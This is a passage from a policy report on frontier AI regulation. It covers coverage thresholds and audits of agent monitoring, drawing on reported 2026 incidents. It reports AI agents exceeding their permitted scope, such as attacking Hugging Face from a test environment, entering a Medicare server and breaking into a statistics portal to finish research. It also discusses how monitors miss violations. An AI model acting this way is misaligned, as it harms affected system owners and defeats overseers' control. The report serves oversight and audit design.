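Governments already restrict models based on their capabilities, without a published standard. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 because of its hacking skills. Within weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's test environment. Restricting customers' access did not limit what the company's internal agents could do.

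A high capability threshold would also miss simple break-ins. The Medicare server carried out instructions without requiring a password, so an agent far below the Critical level could have entered it. Capability also doesn't show how often a model acts outside its permitted scope. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted attacks far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1, and the successor is unlikely to have been so much worse at hacking. Capability levels can help decide which models need a behaviour test, but they are not a substitute for the test.

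### What the agent can reach

An access threshold applies when an agent gets certain tools, such as a browser, a command line or a set of credentials, regardless of how powerful the model is. A model that can only return text to its user can't enter a server, whatever its size.

The definition has to cover internet access that nobody intended. Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet connection, and OpenAI's agents had no direct one. A duty that applied only to runs with approved internet access would have missed both cases. It would be safer to apply the duty whenever an agent can run code or send a request to any other machine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used almost the same criterion to decide which runs to stop.

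An access threshold alone would cover too many systems. A shop's AI assistant that looks up prices in the shop's own catalogue would meet it, because the assistant sends requests to another machine, and so would many other agents that small businesses run. Making each of those businesses pay for tens of thousands of test runs would be unreasonable. The threshold therefore needs a second condition that limits the duty to developers who can do the testing.

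### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. According to Hashim, Ball joined OpenAI, a company that such a law would regulate, about a year later.

The 2026 incidents offer one reason to place the duty on the company, because many of the failures were not specific to one model. At OpenAI, separate runs shared a software service, and agents based on a different model later reused material that earlier agents had left there. The same security staff handled the alarms whichever model had set them off. A duty on the company would cover its environments, monitors and incident response, and would still apply if a new model fell just below a compute threshold.

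The duty would also apply to few companies, since the 33 models on Epoch's list come from only 12 developers. Epoch's projected growth to 200 models would be much easier to handle if a regulator supervised developers rather than individual models, because many of the models would come from companies the regulator already knew.

Revenue is a crude way to select those companies. A well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. A rule based on revenue could also cover a supermarket chain that has billions in sales but may never train a model. The state laws avoid this second problem by applying their heaviest duties only to companies that exceed both the compute and the revenue threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's law also counts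 the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

Spending on AI development would probably be a better measure. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted along with the final training run. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A spending threshold would have captured that growth, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Companies would have some freedom to decide what to book as research, but auditors already deal with similar questions in company accounts.

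### Open-weight and smaller developers

A company that publishes a model's weights can't see or stop what other people's agents do with it. If the law required every developer to monitor its models after release, nobody could lawfully publish weights. Developers of open-weight models could still test them before publication and monitor their own training runs. The duty to monitor later use would have to fall on whoever runs the agent, because only they have the records.

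Because fine-tuning is cheap, outsiders can change a published model's behaviour in ways its developer never tested. Holding the original developer responsible for every modified version would be unfair. But the developer can reasonably include some cheap fine-tuning in its tests, to see how easily it removes the model's good behaviour.

Smaller developers worry mostly about cost. At the prices of the UK institute's hardest hacking test, 30,000 runs would cost roughly $5 million to $13 million. That is 1 to 3 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but between a quarter and two thirds for a start-up with $20 million. Tests based on ordinary tasks would be cheaper, and a public institute could run a shared test for small companies, but the start-up would still pay a far larger share of its revenue than OpenAI.

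These concerns justify different duties, but not an exemption for all open-weight models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers had asked for the attacks, so the test did not measure how the model behaves unasked, but it does show that a model anyone can download has serious hacking skills. Such models are also the easiest for a regulator to examine, because the regulator can run them without the developer's permission.

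### Applying the thresholds to the 2026 incidents

The table applies one example of each threshold to the main incidents. The compute entries for Claude rely on Nesov's guesses. The capability entries use OpenAI's High level and are judgements based on what the agents did.

| Incident and model | Model: more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Model: High level in hacking | Company: revenue above $500 million | Activity: agent could run code or send requests | Model on the market at the time |
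|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI research model | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medicare, non-public OpenAI model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
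| Anthropic's tests, research model | Unknown | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK institute's tests, mainly Claude Mythos 5 | Probably | Probably | No, a government body ran them | Yes | Unclear |

If the threshold were 10²⁵, most of the uncertain compute entries would probably become "yes". Epoch estimates the training compute of even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The models' size made less difference than the setting in which they ran. All the runs in the table took place during training or testing. The most serious of Anthropic's break-ins involved Opus 4.7, probably the model in the table most likely to fall below the American threshold. At least three of the models were unreleased, which matters under the EU's AI Act because lawyers dispute whether its duties begin before release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and the copies that attacked Hugging Face were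 running in an internal test with reduced safeguards. A duty that depended on whether a model had been released would therefore treat two agents in the same attack differently.

California's definition of a reportable incident excluded the Medicare break-in, and the model's size and unreleased status were not the reason. Covering more models would change little unless lawmakers also changed what developers have to report.

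The table makes revenue look like a better criterion for coverage than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these incidents by searching their own records. Small companies may not keep such records or have the money to search them, so their absence from the table is weak evidence that their agents stay within scope.

### Compute first, access or capability second

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter to trigger closer scrutiny and some precautions, but advises against basing high-stakes decisions on compute. A testing duty could follow this approach. A developer would come under the law once it began any training run meant to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. From then on, the duty would apply to every run of any of its models, large or small, in which an agent could run code or send requests to another machine.

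The developer would know both facts before the run started, because it plans the compute for a large training run in advance and chooses which tools to give the agent. No one would need a dangerous test to find out whether the duty applied. Isolation and monitoring could therefore begin with the first run, and the developer would have to complete a behaviour test before giving the agent access to the live web.

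A model's capability would then determine how strict the duty was. A model that reached the High level in an isolated test might need a second layer of isolation and an outside evaluator, while a weaker one would need only the basic checks. This is still somewhat circular, because a model must be tested to decide how strictly to test it, but misjudging its capability would do less harm because the basic checks would already apply.

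This design would have covered all six of the developers' cases in the table if each company had begun a run above 10²⁵, which is almost certain. With a per-model threshold of 10²⁶, Opus 4.7 would probably not be covered. A lower threshold is also easier to justify when access is the second condition, because a developer would have little extra work for a model that has no tools.

The filter would still miss the UK institute, which trains no frontier models. Outside testers would need a separate rule that applied whenever they gave tools to a developer's model and switched off its safeguards. The filter would also miss a company that built a capable agent from another developer's published weights, and a developer efficient enough to stay below the threshold. The EU's power to designate smaller models would help with both if lawmakers extended it to companies that modify models. The regulator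 could base designations on its own tests of published models and on reports of break-ins.

As training becomes more efficient, a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would also miss increasingly capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. Lawmakers could let the regulator lower the threshold each year, but every reduction would cover developers with less money for testing. The regulator would have to provide cheaper shared tests before lowering it very far.

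## How compliance could be audited

A developer can report that it complies with a testing and monitoring duty while some of its agents run unmonitored. To detect this, an outsider has to check the developer's records and test its monitors. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a company follows its safety rules from whether those rules are adequate. An audit of rules on unauthorized access has to assess both, because staff could follow a monitoring procedure exactly and still miss most break-ins.

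### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts with a list of the models the law covers and every environment in which their agents run, including contractors' test environments. Developers keep many versions of a model, and some internal versions have more tools and permissions than the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose lead author works at the auditing research institute AVERI, uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The developer supplies the list, so the auditor needs to check it against records that staff keep for other reasons, such as which projects used which computers. If a group of machines ran for three weeks and no listed model accounts for the time, the auditor asks what ran on them.

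Next, the auditor compares the monitor's records with network records from machines that the agents can't reach. Suppose 2.4 million connections left the developer's environments in a week, and 2,397,000 of them match a run that the monitor checked. The other 3,000 came from activity the monitor didn't cover. They may be software updates, but connections from an unmonitored agent would also be unmatched. The comparison doesn't show whether the monitor correctly judged the runs it checked.

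The auditor then chooses some of the developer's behaviour tests and reruns them. If the developer reported 200 scenarios and misreported 20 of them, a random sample of 20 would have about an 11 per cent chance of including none of the misreported ones. Rerunning 40 lowers that to about 1 per cent. Results vary between runs, so the auditor should compare violation rates. The auditor also has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses.

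For each past incident, the auditor works out when the agent acted, when an alarm went off, when staff understood the alarm and when the owner of the affected system learned of the incident. These times should come from the original alerts and messages, because a company's summary may leave out an alarm that staff dismissed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An auditor could tell from a timeline of each incident, but not from the total, whether detection and reporting had improved.

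Finally, the auditor interviews staff in confidence. A written procedure may allow the on-call engineer to stop a run, but only the engineer can say whether anyone would feel able to do so overnight. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management.

### What 60 planted violations can prove

The auditor tests the monitor by planting simulated violations among ordinary runs. If the auditor plants 60 and the monitor flags them all, the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs gives 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than about 3/60, or 5 per cent, of such violations.

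One miss in 60 would lower the limit to about 92 per cent, and three misses to about 88 per cent. To support a claim of 99 per cent, the auditor would need about 300 planted violations and no misses.

The claim holds only for violations like those planted. If 20 of the 60 used an exposed key, 20 went through an outside service and 20 sent commands through a public page, the limit for each method would be only about 86 per cent. The monitor could do much worse on methods that nobody planted. If 30 per cent of real violations used a new method and the monitor caught half of those, its overall detection rate would be 85 per cent even if it caught all the others.

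An auditor who tests a monitor with planted violations also needs people who look for new ways past it. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such a search can't produce a detection rate, because the tester keeps only the attacks that work, but it shows what the next set of planted violations should include.

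An auditor who tests a monitor with planted violations has to count its false alarms over the same period, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch every planted violation. The auditor also has to check that staff responded correctly to the planted violations.

### What an auditor can see

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into four tiers. An auditor examining OpenAI's alarm of 27 June could use structural sources, such as published frameworks, organization charts and board minutes, to find out who had the authority to stop the tests. Procedural sources, such as internal instructions and incident reports, could show what staff were supposed to do after an alarm. Operational sources, such as messages and interviews, could show that on-call staff advised against stopping. Only technical sources, including logs, monitors and the model itself, could show what the agents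 were doing and whether the monitor would catch it again.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance by the auditor's access, time and methods. The table applies these levels to unauthorized access to computer systems. The cost estimates are theirs, and they call them very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What an audit can establish | What it can't rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
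| 1: weeks to a few months | The model through a remote connection, with filters on and off; selected documents | Whether the model often leaves its scope in standard tests | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: several months | Samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across teams | Whether the developer ran its tests as described and followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems in unsampled environments; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
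| 3: several years | All models, systems and staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

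The five steps above need roughly level 2. Comparing the records of every environment, rather than a sample, would need level 3. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, in both cases only if large investments began soon.

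Most earlier outside checks were at level 1 or below. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Those tests can show a model's abilities, but not whether the company's test environments are closed or how its staff handle alarms.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The negotiations that followed were mainly about what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control over this as late as 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

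Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

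Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would detect it.
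- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

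These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same report, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

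Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the central task of a compliance audit. Apollo comes closest, because it will examine whether models tried to undermine their developer during internal use. But an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to finish its research may not be working against its developer, so Apollo's study could miss it. METR's agreement with Anthropic suits an audit better because it lets METR publish findings on incidents and company practices.

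### German proposals for compulsory inspection

Both companies admitted evaluators voluntarily and could end the arrangements. In November 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organizations, and its AI testing venture TÜV AI.Lab proposed independent tests of powerful models during development, before release and in operation. *Frontier-KI*, an article in the German trade magazine *manage it*, stresses that this is a political demand and not yet law. Inspectors would consider a model's capabilities, safeguards and real conditions of use together, and the tests would also cover models built outside Europe. Organizations that know a particular industry, such as energy or transport, would contribute their expertise.

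Testing during development would cover the stage when most of the 2026 break-ins happened. The TÜV organizations would presumably carry out some of the inspections, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal. A regulator would have to check whether inspectors who know factories and vehicles can also judge a training environment for AI agents.

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, wants rules that go beyond companies' own promises and a body that checks whether companies comply. In an interview with Der Spiegel, which onvista reported in October, she said regulation should start with technical questions about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it the task and what it is allowed to do. If the records of every run included those four facts, an auditor could match a connection to an agent and its permissions in minutes.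 Plattner did not say whether the BSI should do the checking.

### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Employees may know about a dismissed alarm or an unlisted test environment that a sample of records would not reveal. But Homewood and colleagues note that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, have a financial interest in the company's success or are bound by confidentiality agreements. They suggest anonymous reporting, private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what staff may tell a reviewer.

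OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals could weaken later audits even if they were justified.

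The terms for Apollo add another obstacle. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may state that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Requiring independent confirmation is reasonable, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. However, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which defeats the purpose of a confidential report.

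A law could protect anything an employee tells an accredited auditor in good faith, regardless of confidentiality agreements, and let the auditor choose whom to interview. Existing protections in California and Illinois cover reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, so they may not cover concerns about a seemingly minor alarm. For the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for employees who reveal undeclared computing. The auditor would use employees' reports to decide which logs to demand as proof.

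### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, shows how close the ties between developer and auditor can be. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

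Defenders of paid auditors can argue that reputation discourages lax audits, because an auditor that approves unsafe companies loses its value to honest ones. Homewood and colleagues accept that this helps, but note that small auditors may depend heavily on a single large client. Illinois' ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest incentive to approve a company, but auditors still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again.

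Brundage and colleagues consider funding audits through insurers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy. They don't recommend any of these options yet because evidence on how well they work is limited. For a legal duty, the simplest solution seems to be a levy, with the regulator choosing the auditor, since developers would still pay but couldn't choose a lenient firm. One level 2 audit a year for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would cost at least $12 million a year in total.

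Some nonprofit evaluators use their own funds, but they still need the developer's permission to access its models. Under a voluntary system, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the developer's next model. A legal right of access would remove that risk.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Assigning a team of six to each of the 12 developers identified by Epoch would require 72 people, more than METR and Apollo employed together.

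Even six evaluators may be too few for one developer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his comparison with bank examiners is fair, because Anthropic itself likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work in bigger teams with decades of established practice.

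Homewood and colleagues suggest that large accounting firms and AI specialists such as METR conduct audits together. The accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, while the specialists understand frontier AI but have less experience of compliance reviews and protecting secrets. Accountants could check incident timelines and interview records while the specialists plant violations and rerun tests. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academic researchers to take part in audits.

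Auditors could use AI models to read far more records than people can, but they would have to test those models as they test the developer's monitor. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as writing that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor could plant known violations in the records and see how many its own AI tools find.

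### Trade secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will pass valuable methods to a competitor or expose weaknesses to attackers. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this danger with the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who found a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One. They recommend recording which files reviewers open, limiting each reviewer's access to what the task requires, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

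Anthropic has also separated METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

An audit for unauthorized access requires access to fewer trade secrets than most other safety audits. The auditor has to see network connections, agents' actions, alarms and response times, but rarely the model's architecture. Training tasks are harder to leave out of the audit because agents can learn to break out of their environments while attempting them. The auditor could examine a random sample of tasks on the developer's premises and publish only the percentage that have serious loopholes.

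If the auditor finds a flaw that lets agents avoid the monitor, the regulator could receive the full report immediately, and the public version could omit the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Those grounds are broad enough to cover nearly everything an auditor would ask for. If the law required audits, someone other than the developer should decide disputes about whether those grounds apply.

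### Models that change every week

An audit can go out of date within days if the developer gives its agents a new tool or changes the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Brundage and colleagues propose basing how often each item is checked on how fast it changes. An auditor might review the chain of command for incidents once a year, repeat behaviour tests for each new model, and check the monitor continuously.

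Continuous checks need not be expensive. If the auditor plants five violations a week, a monitor whose detection rate suddenly drops to 50 per cent has about a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one in the first week. An annual test might not reveal the drop for months. Over a year, the auditor would plant 260 violations, and if the monitor caught them all, its average detection rate for those kinds of violation would be above about 98.8 per cent.

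The auditor's approval should also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the tools and the monitor's settings. Under what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, a material change would automatically suspend or downgrade the approval until someone had reviewed the change. Regulators would have to define a material change carefully. If every small update suspended approval, developers might delay security fixes, but if only a new model triggered suspension, the auditor could miss a change that gave an existing agent access to the live web.

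### Reports that reassure without testing

An auditor can confirm that a company has a monitoring policy, a response team and a signed safety case without learning whether any of them works. Almost any conduct complies with a framework that only requires the company to "monitor agents appropriately". Homewood and colleagues recommend turning vague promises into specific controls and testing a random selection. For example, the company could promise that a person will review every urgent alarm within 30 minutes, and the auditor could check 50 alarms against the times in the log.

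Outside reviewers can refuse to endorse a weak argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the report's reliance on a staff survey, citing the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. The review dealt with automated research rather than unauthorized access, but it is a useful model for audit reports because it identifies the evidence behind a claim and explains why that evidence is too weak.

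An audit report on unauthorized access should state the level of assurance, which environments the auditor did not examine, how many violations were planted and how many were caught, the false-alarm rate, and every request for access that the developer refused. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can when a company withholds its accounts.
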